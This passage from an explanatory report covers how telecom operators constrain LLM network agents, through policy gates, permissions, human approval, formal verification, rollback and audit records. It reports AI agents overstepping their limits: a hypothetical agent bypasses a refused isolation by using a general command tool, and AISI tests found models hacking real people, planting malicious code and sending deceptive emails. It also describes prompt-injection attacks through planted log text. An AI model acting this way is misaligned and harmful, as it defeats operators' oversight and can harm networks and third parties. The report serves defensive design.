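Ericsson says that the only sure way to prevent prompt injection is to separate instructions from data, and that the nature of LLMs makes this impossible. The gate's result is consistent with this. In the 240 attack instances, the gate blocked 198 proposals, the same as the number of unsafe actions the undefended agents took. The models were misled as often with the gate as without it, but the gate kept the resulting proposals from reaching the network.

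For an operator mainly worried about outages, that is a very good result, and it does not depend on which model proposes the change. The gate does less against attacks that need no tool call. An attacker may only want a summary that leaves out a break-in, or a wrong diagnosis that keeps engineers busy while customers are offline. An attacker who knows about the gate might also try to influence the people who approve changes. If a misled agent drafts a convincing change request and an engineer approves it, the record is genuine and the gate will let the change through.

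Operators can reduce this risk by limiting what an agent may do after it reads untrusted text. David C recommends that when an LLM processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads firewall logs would then have no right to change the firewall, because the logs can contain text from strangers, who have no such right. Taken literally, this rule would prevent most automatic repairs, because diagnosing a fault usually means reading logs. Separating models into trusted and untrusted zones, which Ericsson lists among its layers of defence, could avoid this problem. One agent could read the logs and pass on only a device name and a fault code from a fixed list, and a second agent, which never sees the logs, could propose the repair. The first agent might still name the wrong device, but it could not pass on an attacker's instructions.

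Blocked proposals are also useful evidence of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* describes a commercial service for radio networks that logs its agents' tool calls and requires approval for riskier operations. If a gate keeps blocking changes to the same router, engineers can use a record of tool calls like this to find the ticket or log line that prompted them and remove it before another agent reads it.

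## How much authority an agent gets and whether it stays within it

A policy gate can block an unapproved filter change only if the agent has to go through the gate. An agent that has an administrator's password for the router can log in and make the change directly. Operators therefore have to decide what an agent can access, as well as which of its proposals to accept.

### Capability, access and authority

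An agent's capability is what it can work out and do, such as writing a correct filter. Its access is what its tools and passwords technically let it change, and its authority is what the operator allows it to change without further approval. Access is often much wider than authority. An agent may have authority only to restart ports on one router, while its account can edit every filter in the network. The extra access does no harm until a misread ticket, a prompt injection or an unexpected plan leads the agent to use it.

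The usual remedy is least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task needs. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), a draft for discussion among internet researchers, applies it to network agents using an existing standard for access to router settings. Every agent gets its own user identity, and rules specify which devices and settings it may access and whether it may create, read, update, delete or execute.

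Suppose a network has 400 routers and five kinds of operation, which makes 2,000 combinations of router and operation. An agent that reads data from three routers and updates one of them needs permission for four of these, so a shared administrator account would give it 1,996 more than it needs. Giving each agent its own identity also lets engineers see which agent made a change and suspend that agent without stopping the others.

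Such rules restrict the kind of change an agent can make but not its content, so an agent with permission to update the filters on router B2 can still install a bad one. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Cui and colleagues let an agent belong to several groups, and an agent that joins a second group for one job may keep the extra rights long afterwards unless somebody removes them.

### Narrow tools and the general tool that undoes them

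Operators can also limit an agent by how they design its tools. The table compares four tools an agent might have for handling faults.

| Tool | What the agent fills in | What one bad call can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read alarms | Router | Nothing to the network, though the text may mislead the agent |
| Restart port | Router and port | Interrupt the traffic on one port |
| Isolate router | Router | Remove a healthy router and overload its neighbours |
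| Run command | Router and any text | Anything that the account behind the tool may do |

Suppose an operator provides the first three tools and requires an engineer's approval before the agent isolates a router. Later, somebody adds "run command" because the agent needs to run an unusual diagnostic test. The agent then decides that B2 is faulty and asks to isolate it, but the engineer refuses. The agent is still trying to stop the packet loss, so it uses "run command" to switch off B2's ports one at a time, which isolates the router. The approval rule didn't prevent this because it covered only the tool named "isolate router".

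Giving the tool a read-only account, so that the router itself rejects forbidden commands, is safer than searching the text for them. A search would help a little, but there are usually several ways to phrase the same change. If the agent sometimes has to make changes, a separate, narrow tool can do that with a different account.

A tool that lets an agent edit its own settings is riskier still. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) warns that such an agent may alter the layer that is supposed to constrain it. On a network, the tool could be an ordinary file editor on the server that stores the agent's list of tools. The paper also cites a survey of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The survey treats choosing which tools to expose as a security decision that comes before the model makes any call. MCP makes new tools easy to connect, so operators should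 probably review each addition as carefully as they would a new user account.

Credentials, the passwords or digital keys that prove who a program is, can expire quickly. An agent might receive a key that works only on B2 and only for 15 minutes. If it does ten such jobs a day, it holds a working key for two and a half hours instead of 24. A thief who finds an expired key in a log can't use it. Short-lived keys don't protect against the agent's own mistakes, because a harmful command takes about a second. They also make the agent depend on the system that issues them. At Rogers, a key service that ran over the failed core would have gone down too, so engineers need a way in that doesn't rely on that service.

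### What Meta's Confucius may do alone

Confucius is Meta's framework for building LLM applications that manage its network. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Confucius had been running for two years and had more than 60 applications. It represents a job as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows show which steps must come before others and no path leads back to an earlier step. For a router upgrade, the steps might be to check the neighbours' spare capacity, move the traffic, upgrade the router and test it. Such a plan has to end, so it should avoid the endless loops that Alibaba's builders saw when their agents planned freely.

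According to Zhang and colleagues, Confucius builds these graphs from procedures and tools that Meta's engineers already use. It can interpret a request, put the steps together and coordinate approved procedures by itself. The workflow must pass verification and validation before any step that may change the network. Wang and colleagues at Meta use the company's existing network checks for this and add their own to prevent regressions, where something that used to work stops working.

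Confucius therefore cannot give itself permission to change the network. This does not settle whether a person or a program gives final approval for a particular change, and the answer may differ between applications. The 60 applications are good evidence that engineers find the framework useful, but weaker evidence about how much authority it has, because an application that only reads data counts the same as one that reroutes traffic.

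OSS-GPT, an experimental system that Zhang and colleagues also review, has a simpler rule. It plans a series of calls to an operator's support systems, and a person has to validate every call that creates, updates or deletes the state of a service. Ordinary code can easily enforce this rule. However, correcting a typo in a service's description requires the same validation as deleting the service, so reviewers may spend much of their time on harmless changes.

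### What Deutsche Telekom's radio agents may do alone

Deutsche Telekom gives its RAN Guardian Agent more freedom over a much smaller job. The system went live in Germany in November 2025 and prepares the RAN for crowds. Geelen, in a company announcement, describes three steps:

1. One agent searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates their place and size.
2. A second agent checks whether the nearby antennas have enough capacity, watches the load in real time and recommends measures.
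3. A third agent carries them out, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting the configuration, and records the results.

Deutsche Telekom also says the system can switch off certain frequency bands in quiet periods. These are changes to a live network, and the company says the agent makes them autonomously.

The published numbers suggest that the agent acts fairly rarely. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the agent took more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in the first month. During Carnival in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites serving about 130 large events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company says the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute, but does not report how many adjustments helped or had to be reversed.

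Speed explains better than workload why the agent acts by itself, because a crowd can overload a site before an engineer has looked at the proposal. A hundred actions a month is about three a day, and an engineer who spent five minutes on each could approve them all in little more than eight hours. But the agent had also identified 237,000 events for 2026. If one in a hundred needed an adjustment, that would be six or seven a day, and many would fall on the same weekends.

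The first agent reads text that anyone can write, so a prankster could invent a street party. The second step reduces this risk because it measures the real load on the antennas. If no crowd arrives, the measurements should give the third agent no reason to adjust anything, although it might still prepare for the event in advance.

Deutsche Telekom is extending this approach to the rest of its network. Its next system, MINDR, is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the RAN, transport network and core, with what the company calls "controlled remediation". Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator will still require human approval for critical changes.

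How much this restricts the agents depends on which changes count as critical. Switching off a frequency band at three in the morning may be routine in a city with overlapping antennas, but in a village with one antenna it could remove the only band that reaches a farmhouse. An operator would therefore do better to classify changes by how many customers they could affect and how quickly they can be undone than to rely on a list of critical commands.

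The table sets these systems beside Alibaba's fault finder, BiAn.

| System | What it may do alone | What needs someone or something else |
|---|---|---|
| BiAn | Rank suspect devices | Engineers decide what to do |
| OSS-GPT (experimental) | Plan calls and read data | A person validates every call that changes a service |
| Confucius | Build plans and coordinate approved procedures | Workflows pass checks before they may change the network |
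| RAN Guardian | Reallocate radio resources and adjust sites around events | People approve critical changes, under the company's general policy |

### What the person approving a change needs to see

Human approval is only as good as the information the reviewer sees. Suppose an agent had proposed the filter deletion at Rogers, and the reviewer's screen had shown the commands, a note that their syntax was valid and a confidence score of 94 out of 100. An engineer could easily have approved it. If the screen had also shown that the core routers would receive a flood of extra routes and had no overload limit, the engineer would have had a good reason to refuse.

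Cui and colleagues want the reviewer to be able to judge whether the change fits the goal, whether the data behind it is complete and recent, how much of the network it affects, and whether it needs more checks. They include a confidence score in their design but write in the same draft that such scores are not enough. They also propose showing what would happen without the change, for example how much packet loss would rise. That comparison could push reviewers towards approval because it describes the harm from waiting, so the screen should also show the damage the change could do if the agent is wrong.

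Some of the reviewer's information should come from outside the agent, because an agent misled by a planted log entry can use accurate details to support the wrong repair. A separate test of B2, which the agent neither chose nor summarised, gives the reviewer a much better chance of catching the mistake.

### Automation bias and the number of approvals

Even with good information, people may approve a proposal because it came from a machine that is usually right. This tendency, called automation bias, gets harder to resist as an agent improves, because reviewers see fewer mistakes. If an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 5% are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let ten bad changes through. If a better agent is wrong only 1% of the time, but its reviewers grow complacent and catch only 20% of the errors, eight bad changes still get through. The agent makes one-fifth as many errors,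 but the network gets only two fewer bad changes.

These percentages are invented, because there seems to be no published experiment in which network engineers review an agent's changes, some of them wrong. Cui and colleagues list automation bias as an open question, along with how to help people decide under time pressure. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in a July 2026 test, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and the developer refused it. This is encouraging, but the developer was reviewing a stranger's contribution. An engineer who has approved 500 good proposals from the company's own agent may look less closely at the next one.

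Operators could measure how often their reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and automatically blocking any that are approved. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 91%. That estimate is rough, but it would show whether the approval step stops bad proposals. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they made their mistakes independently, but they would probably catch fewer if both read the same summary, because they would tend to miss the same errors.

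The number of changes also makes it hard for people to approve each one. Alibaba's automation resolves 2,377 anomalies in a typical week. If an engineer spent five minutes approving each fix, the work would take 198 hours a week, or about five full-time engineers. A single full-time engineer would have about a minute for each fix.

It makes sense to require human approval only for changes that need it, but something then has to identify those changes, and the algorithm that did this at Rogers got it wrong. An agent should not be able to set the risk rating of its own proposals, because a mistaken diagnosis could then also lead it to skip the review.

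People can't approve individual actions in the fastest control loops. One of the two standard controllers for the radio access network (RAN) works on loops of 10 milliseconds to one second, which allows up to 100 decisions a second. People can only approve the goal and the limits beforehand, and ordinary code has to enforce those limits while the loop runs.

### When a model goes beyond its task

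Most permission schemes are designed for mistakes and outside attackers, but a model may also choose a forbidden route to its goal without anyone tricking it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, discovered a serious case in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability and found that some of the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic models took 19 actions aimed at hacking outsiders.

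The Record reports that the agents created false online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to developers. AISI found no resulting harm. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases the agent chose the harmful method at once even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended, so lack of ability does not fully explain the behaviour.

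The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking. Axios reports that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet and could not tell when they understood that their actions were real. AISI saw no clear sign that the same thing would happen outside testing.

AISI is examining the incident as a question of both security and AI alignment (whether models act as people intend), according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project.

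None of this measures how often a network agent would exceed its authority. A hacking test rewards breaking into systems, while a network agent might be trying to end packet loss. The refused request to isolate B2 is similar, though, because the agent has a goal, one way of reaching it is blocked, and another way works. An operator should not rely on a sentence in the prompt to keep the agent from using the other way. MLex quotes AISI's warning that agents can "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", and AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its own tests.

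An agent can also have more access than the people who run it believe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet only because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. An operator should therefore test what an agent's account can do instead of relying on its documented permissions.

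In September 2026, an AI system was reported to have accessed an Australian government portal. According to Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, the system got in after its initial request was denied. The model may have looked for another way in, or the portal may have wrongly accepted a second request. Either way, one refusal did not prevent access, which is relevant to any agent with several tools. The case does not show how a network agent would respond to a refusal.

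Blame can be hard to assign even when an agent works inside the company that built it. Press reports linked an interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, while Amazon replied that access settings were at fault. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a harmful action and overly permissive settings can allow it. Better settings are usually the quicker fix, since an operator can change them the same day but can't retrain a supplier's model. But Amazon's explanation would not make the agent's choice a good one, and the next operator might have equally permissive settings.

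### Should agents run the radio network?

Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, argue for much broader delegation. Today's RAN uses separate machine-learning models for jobs such as saving energy and raising speed, and the models can undo each other's work. They also behave erratically in situations unlike their training data, and none can read a manufacturer's notice about a faulty part. Gajjar and Shah would put an LLM in charge of these models to find the cause of a fault, write a repair script, reroute traffic and book a field engineer's visit.

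They answer the objection that LLMs are too slow by dividing the work by speed. A large model would set policy in loops longer than a second, small language models would work in loops between 10 milliseconds and a second, and the existing narrow models would keep making the millisecond decisions. This is a reasonable answer about speed, but it makes the question of authority harder. The small language model would rewrite the narrow model's operating limits and its reward function, the score that the narrow model tries to maximise. One bad rewrite could affect thousands of decisions before a person noticed. Limits that the language model can change do not protect the network from that model, so at least some limits should be in code that it cannot edit.

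In the paper's experiment, an agent checked radio logs against standard test cases. When it received all the logs at once, every answer was wrong. An ordinary MCP connection gave accurate results but used over 1.6 million tokens. A version adapted to telecom data cut this by about 81%, to roughly 300,000, without losing accuracy. This makes a supervising agent cheaper to run, but it is little help in deciding whether the agent should be allowed to reroute traffic. Gajjar and Shah call for more research on verification and on protection against prompt injection.

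Results from operators also give some support for delegating authority to agents. The Finnish operator Elisa says AI automation has cut its network incidents by more than 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). This is the company's own figure, and "AI automation" can include rules and conventional machine learning. At Alibaba, rules and automated fixes already handle about 92% of the anomalies in a typical week, so a large fall in incidents does not require an LLM with authority over the network.

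Other operators prefer to delegate in stages. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange describes a path from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within set boundaries, and eventually coordinating work across the network. He stresses that operators have to earn trust and prove business value at each step. GÉANT (2026), which connects Europe's research networks, reached a similar view from a small trial. Its engineers found that using MCP tools over several steps was one of the weakest points, and concluded that the model should not be the workflow itself. In their design, agents interpret the request and look up the details. Fixed code then proposes the change, waits for approval and applies it.

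The cautious side has the better evidence for now. RAN Guardian acts on its own, but it makes only a few kinds of change at known sites, and the load on the antennas soon shows whether an adjustment worked. A general orchestrator would face unfamiliar faults, where a wrong repair could spread from one part of the network to another. Gajjar and Shah are probably right that such faults need a system with a view of the whole network. That supports letting an agent read from the RAN, transport and core together, but an operator can do this without letting it write to all three.

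## Checking a change before, during and after it is made

An agent that can read from the whole network but not write to it is still useful if other software carries out its proposals. Zhang and colleagues describe a design in which the LLM drafts a change and ordinary code checks it, applies it through the operator's existing controllers, monitors the result and undoes the change if necessary. A draft that fails a check goes back to the LLM with the reason. If the operator requires human approval, the reviewer sees the draft after the automatic checks and before anything changes.

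Zhang and colleagues want the draft to state, along with its commands, what information it relies on, which devices it affects, which assumptions still need testing and what would trigger a rollback to the earlier state. For example, if an agent assumed that a link had room for more traffic, software can test that assumption again just before the change, but only if the draft states it.

### One routing change, six checks

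Suppose traffic for a branch office enters the network at router A, then passes through routers B and D to reach the office. Engineers want to take B out of service, so they ask an agent to send the traffic through router C instead. The office uses the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.1, written as 10.1.0.0/16. The agent proposes one command on A that sends traffic for these addresses to C.

| Check | What it can stop | What can get past it |
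|---|---|---|
| Syntax | An impossible range, such as 10.1.0.0/61 (the last number can't exceed 32) | A valid range that belongs to another office |
| Formal verification | A path that fails for some of the office's addresses | A link that is too small for the traffic |
| Digital twin | An overloaded link | Traffic that has grown since the twin's last update |
| Limited rollout | A bug in C's software that no model includes | An overload that starts only when all the traffic moves |
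| Monitoring | Packet loss that continues unnoticed | Harm to something nobody measures |
| Rollback | A long outage after a detected mistake | A change that nobody can undo, or a router that nobody can reach |

The syntax check is the easiest to run and the weakest. Liu and colleagues point out that a router can accept a command even if the network then behaves incorrectly.

### A proof about every packet

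Formal verification proves that a property holds in every possible case, including those that nobody thought to test. Bilal and colleagues give Batfish as an example. It reads the proposed configurations and works out where each router should send each packet. Such tools are much older than LLM agents. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) cites one from 2013, VeriFlow, which checks properties of a whole network in real time.

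For the branch office, the property could be:

*Every packet that enters at A with a destination in 10.1.0.0/16 reaches D.*

Suppose C has an old rule that sends packets for the lower half of the range to D, and it sends packets for any address it has no rule for to A. The verifier then finds two groups of packets.

| Destination | A sends it to | C sends it to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.127.255 | C | D | Arrives |
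| 10.1.128.0 to 10.1.255.255 | C | A | Circles between A and C until a router discards it |

The property is false, and the verifier can return 10.1.128.0 as an address that fails. A test packet sent to 10.1.5.5 would have arrived, so it would not have revealed the fault. The verifier needs to check only two cases because the routers treat all the addresses in a group alike. Grouping addresses saves far more work when the rules also depend on the sender. Two 32-bit addresses have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years.

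The agent can now add a rule on C for the upper half of the range. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) automates a similar exchange, using an emulated network instead of a proof. A separate program applies each draft to the emulated network and returns a pass or a fault report. The report is added to the next prompt, so if some addresses are unreachable, the prompt includes an instruction to fix the routes in that part of the network. The loop ends with the first draft that passes, which may still have faults that the program didn't test for.

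Formal verification has a similar limit, because it proves only the stated property. Suppose the operator also wants all of the office's traffic to go through a firewall next to B. The new path bypasses the firewall, but the proof still succeeds because every packet reaches D. The verifier could check the firewall too if somebody wrote that requirement as a second property. *Aether* (2026) has LLM agents read the request and choose which checks to run, including performance checks. This would help an operator who forgot about the firewall. As with Clarify's descriptions of new rules, somebody should still read the list of properties in case the LLM misread the request.

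The proof is also about a model of the routers, and the real C may not behave as configured if its software has a bug. The order of the commands matters too. If the agent updates A before C, half the office loses its connection until C has the new rule. Updating C first avoids this, and a verifier can confirm that by checking the network after each command.

### The twin, the trial and the way back

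A digital twin is a model of a network that is kept up to date so engineers can try changes on it first. Suppose the link from C to D can carry 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and the twin shows a load of 4 Gb/s. The office would add 5 Gb/s, so the twin predicts a total of 9 Gb/s, which the link can carry. However, another team moved 2 Gb/s of traffic onto the link after the twin's last update. The real total would be 11 Gb/s, and the routers would have to discard about 9% of it.

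Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin that no longer matches the network gives a false sense of reliability. As a simple precaution, the operator can compare the twin with the live network before each trial. Here the twin shows 4 Gb/s on a link that is carrying 6 Gb/s, so the operator should update it before trusting its results. This comparison would catch a wrong load, but probably not a wrong assumption about how C's software behaves.

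A limited rollout applies the change to part of the traffic first. If a quarter of the office's traffic moves to C, the link's load rises from 6 to 7.25 Gb/s without packet loss. Code that only waits for errors would then allow the rest of the change and overload the link. To prevent this, the code could measure the load, calculate that the other three quarters will bring it to 11 Gb/s, and stop the rollout. The code has to monitor the link as well as the office, because the overload would also affect other customers who use C.

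To roll back, the operator must undo the commands in reverse order, first sending the traffic at A back to B and then removing the new rule from C. Removing the rule first would create the same loop as before. Rollback also works only while the old path exists. If the engineers have switched B off, undoing the change sends the office's traffic to a dead router. They should therefore leave B running until the new path has carried a busy period's traffic, and have a different recovery plan ready for after that.

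### Letting a language model tune a controller

Radio resources need adjusting every few milliseconds, which leaves no time for a trial on a twin. One solution is to let a simple controller take every action and have the LLM adjust only the controller's settings. Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein (2025), in *Symbiotic Agents*, tested this on a 5G network in their laboratory. Its controller gives a group of users a share of the available radio blocks, which are small units of transmission capacity:

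*new share = K × (wanted throughput − current throughput) + current share*

The gain, *K*, determines how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the operator wants 20 megabits per second (Mbps), but the users get 12 Mbps with a 30% share. With a gain of 0.75, the share rises by 6 percentage points to 36%. With a gain of 0.10, it rises by only 0.8 points, so reaching the target takes many more steps.

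The best gain depends on radio conditions. After every three to five adjustments to a new target, ordinary code calculates the average number of steps the controller needed. If the average is above two, the LLM receives its last ten gains with their results and picks a new one. In one run it raised the gain from 0.3 to 0.7, and then to 1.1 and 1.5 when the signal got worse. The controller kept running while the LLM worked.

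The testbed used open-source 5G software and replayed the signal quality that 78 moving vehicles had recorded. The target was 20 Mbps, plus or minus 5 Mbps. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.

| Model | LLM alone | LLM tuning the controller | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8 Mbps | 4.5 Mbps | 2.8 times |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 13.7 Mbps | 4.6 Mbps | 3.0 times |
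| Mistral, 7 billion | 20.5 Mbps | 4.4 Mbps | 4.7 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0 Mbps | 4.8 Mbps | 10 times |

The paper's main result is a fivefold fall in decision errors, but the reduction depends heavily on the model. It was under threefold for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o with a memory of 150 past actions came close to the controller without any help. Its error was 8.8 Mbps, compared with 7.7 Mbps for the controller, but it took 1.1 seconds per decision, while the controller took about a microsecond.

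A controller that engineers tuned by hand also had an error of 4.5 Mbps. An untuned one had an error of 12 Mbps and needed about 61 steps to reach the target. The LLM therefore saved engineers the work of tuning the controller, but did not make the network more accurate than good manual tuning did. But some models tuned it poorly. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters barely improved on the untuned controller, and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters made it much worse, with an error of 21.7 Mbps.

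The paper also reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters took 82 milliseconds to choose a gain, using 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. The controller then reached the target in about 8 milliseconds, most of which was the network's reaction time.

### What the controller guarantees

Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein are partly right to argue that the guarantees come from the controller and so will hold however LLMs change. The controller always computes its answer quickly and by the same formula, and it gives users more capacity when they have too little. But whether it settles on the target depends on the gain, which the LLM may set to any positive number.

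If each extra percentage point of radio blocks adds *g* Mbps, then after one step

*new error = (1 − g × K) × old error*

The error shrinks only if *K* is less than 2/*g*. On the testbed, total capacity varied between about 120 Mbps with a good signal and 30 Mbps with a poor one, so *g* was between 1.2 and 0.3. The gain therefore had to stay below about 1.7 with a good signal, but could go up to 6.7 with a poor one. If a gain of 2 were chosen while the signal was poor, each step would overshoot once the signal recovered and leave an error 40% larger than the one before, until the share reached 0% or 100%. In one set of tests with GPT-4o the gains stayed in a safe range, but nothing in the design required this. A line of code that limits the gain to 1.6 would guarantee a safe gain, at least on this testbed.

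The paper's second kind of agent negotiates for companies that share a radio network. An LLM bargains for each company over how much throughput to provide. Before they bargain, an optimiser solves the problem 100 times with slightly different demands and gives the LLMs a narrow range for the best compromise. With this range, the average error fell from 9.0 to 0.6 Mbps for GPT-4o, and from 18.5 to 1.3 Mbps for the smallest model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters. A well-tuned optimiser alone had an error of 0.9 Mbps, so most of the accuracy probably came from the range it gave the LLMs.

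The range is only an instruction in the prompt, and an agent may bid outside it if it gives a reason. No code rejects such a bid. The paper describes a plan for wider use that adds checks on every number before execution.

A final demonstration combined both kinds of agent and used 44% fewer radio blocks than with a fixed target of 55 Mbps. But for about 100 seconds of the drive, the agents agreed that the service was too poor to be worth running and switched the radio network off, so part of the saving came from providing no service. An operator with emergency calls on that network would need a rule against switching it off that the agents can't negotiate away.

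### Checks that keep running

Most checks happen once, but a change can become unsafe between the check and the moment it takes effect. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose a software layer that keeps checking. This is a form of runtime assurance, an idea from safety-critical systems. In Simplex, an early version, a simple, reliable controller takes over when an advanced one can no longer guarantee safety.

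In their proposal, each decision *d* consists of an action, the assumptions behind it and the things it depends on, such as a shared link. The layer monitors the network's state and treats validity as something that can change over time:

*Valid(d, t) is true if, at time t, the network satisfies the assumptions of d and its dependencies are still acceptable*

If the move to C assumed 5 Gb/s of spare capacity, it was valid while the link carried 4 Gb/s and became invalid when the load reached 6. The layer can respond in five ways:

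- It accepts a change that is still valid.
- It modifies the change, for example by moving only half of the office's traffic.
- It delays the change until the load falls.
- It rejects the change if no safe version exists.
- It rolls back a change that is already in place if its assumptions have failed and the result threatens service.

An LLM can't reliably list its own assumptions, so the layer also uses the operator's rules, a record of the network's state when the agent decided, and experience with earlier decisions. If this information is incomplete, the layer treats a decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. This is safe but could block a lot of useful work because traffic changes every second, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable.

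The layer needs a record of the state before each action and a way to restore it. Moving a running service to another site may not be simple to reverse, so the operator has to prepare a second action that repairs the damage. Belter and Głąbowski want the layer to decide before an action runs whether it is reversible, and to be stricter with irreversible actions.

Time is the other constraint. The decision, the check and the execution all have to fit into one control loop:

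*T(decision) + T(check) + T(execution) ≤ T(loop)*

If a loop takes 100 milliseconds, and the LLM needs 82 of them and the network needs 5 to react, 13 milliseconds are left for checking. That is enough to compare a few numbers with their limits, but probably not to simulate the network. The paper suggests running only the essential checks before each action and doing deeper analysis in the background for later decisions. Checking time also matters in slower loops. If customers are already offline, a ten-minute trial on a digital twin adds ten minutes to the outage. An operator could prepare and test common repairs in advance, so that they need only a quick check during a fault.

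Belter and Głąbowski have not tested the design, so nobody knows how much harm it would prevent or how often it would block a good change. Two large outages, neither caused by an LLM, show why the design might be worth trying but would not be enough.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, an engineer or program at Facebook issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. The outage lasted about six hours, and CircleID (2021) asked why reversing a single change had taken so long.

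The loss of the backbone disabled Facebook's DNS, the system that translates names like facebook.com into addresses. The DNS servers were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, and all of them did. This broke many of the tools that engineers would have used to find the fault. They could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too, so people had to travel to the buildings, where strong physical security delayed them further.

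An agent's policy gate could fail the way the audit tool did. It might also treat a command that measures capacity as harmless and let it through with little checking. The security researcher Fred Cohen argues in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* that "No single act should have this level of consequence." A separate rule that no command may disconnect more than a tenth of the backbone would have limited the damage despite the bug.

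A second check helps most if it doesn't rely on the same information as the first. If both use the same outdated list of network links, one wrong entry can make both checks wrong.

### AWS, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already separated proposal from execution in the system that failed on 19 October 2025. One program, the Planner, wrote plans for the DNS records of a widely used database service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the failure happened in this order:

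1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began applying it.
2. Unusual delays slowed it down. In the meantime, the Planner produced many newer plans and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main address and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up process deleted the old plan, which removed every address for the service.

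The deletion also left the system in a state that its own automation could not repair, so engineers had to restore the DNS records. This took a little over two and a half hours, but problems in other services lasted more than 14 hours in total.

Belter and Głąbowski want to prevent this kind of failure, in which a valid decision becomes invalid before it takes effect. Repeating the comparison as part of each write would probably have stopped the old plan. A simple rule that a public service must never have an empty list of addresses might also have stopped it. A network agent has the same gap whenever a change waits for approval. If an engineer approves the move to C at 9:00 and the agent makes it at 9:40, ordinary code should measure the link again at 9:40.

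Monitoring made the AWS outage worse. Health checks on load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so the checks failed even when the equipment was healthy. Automatic code kept removing healthy capacity and putting it back until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way. An automatic rollback needs a similar limit, or a faulty sensor could make it undo hundreds of good changes.

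Recovery also depends on practice. Facebook's earlier drills helped it bring services back without overloading its power systems, but it had never rehearsed the loss of the whole backbone. At AWS, the system that manages physical servers became too overloaded to recover, and engineers had no established procedure for restoring it. AWS is now building tests for that recovery process. Before an agent gets permission to change routes, an operator should rehearse undoing its changes with the normal management network and DNS switched off.

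## Explanations and records of what an agent did

Engineers can undo a bad change only if they can find it, which took about 14 hours at Rogers. An agent can make many more changes in a night than a team of engineers, so an operator needs a reliable way to find out what it did and why. People often call this transparency, but the word covers three different things. Suppose an agent has isolated router B2:

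- An explanation gives a reason for the decision, such as "B2 was dropping packets".
- Evidence lets other people check that reason. The result of a test on B2 is an example.
- A record states what happened, for instance that the agent's account isolated B2 at 01:30 and which engineer approved it.

An agent can give a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis, and a perfect record of B2's isolation does not show that isolating it was a good idea. People also need explanations and records for different purposes.

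| Who | Typical question | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Is B2 really the faulty router? | An explanation, with evidence to check it against |
| Operator's management | Did the agent stay within its authority this month? | Records of every action and of the rules in force |
| Customer | Why is my connection slower than promised? | A short explanation with measured values |
| Investigator | What caused the outage at 9:40? | Complete records that nobody has altered |

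### How engineers explain older network AI

Ericsson describes a controller that saves energy in the RAN by deciding when antennas need to be on. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from how they score. A controller trained this way has no written rules to inspect, so Ericsson used one method to explain it before it reached a customer's live network and another afterwards.

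The first method uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among whatever contributed to it. If a model uses two measurements to score how useful it would be to switch on another antenna, Shapley values divide the credit for that score between the two measurements.

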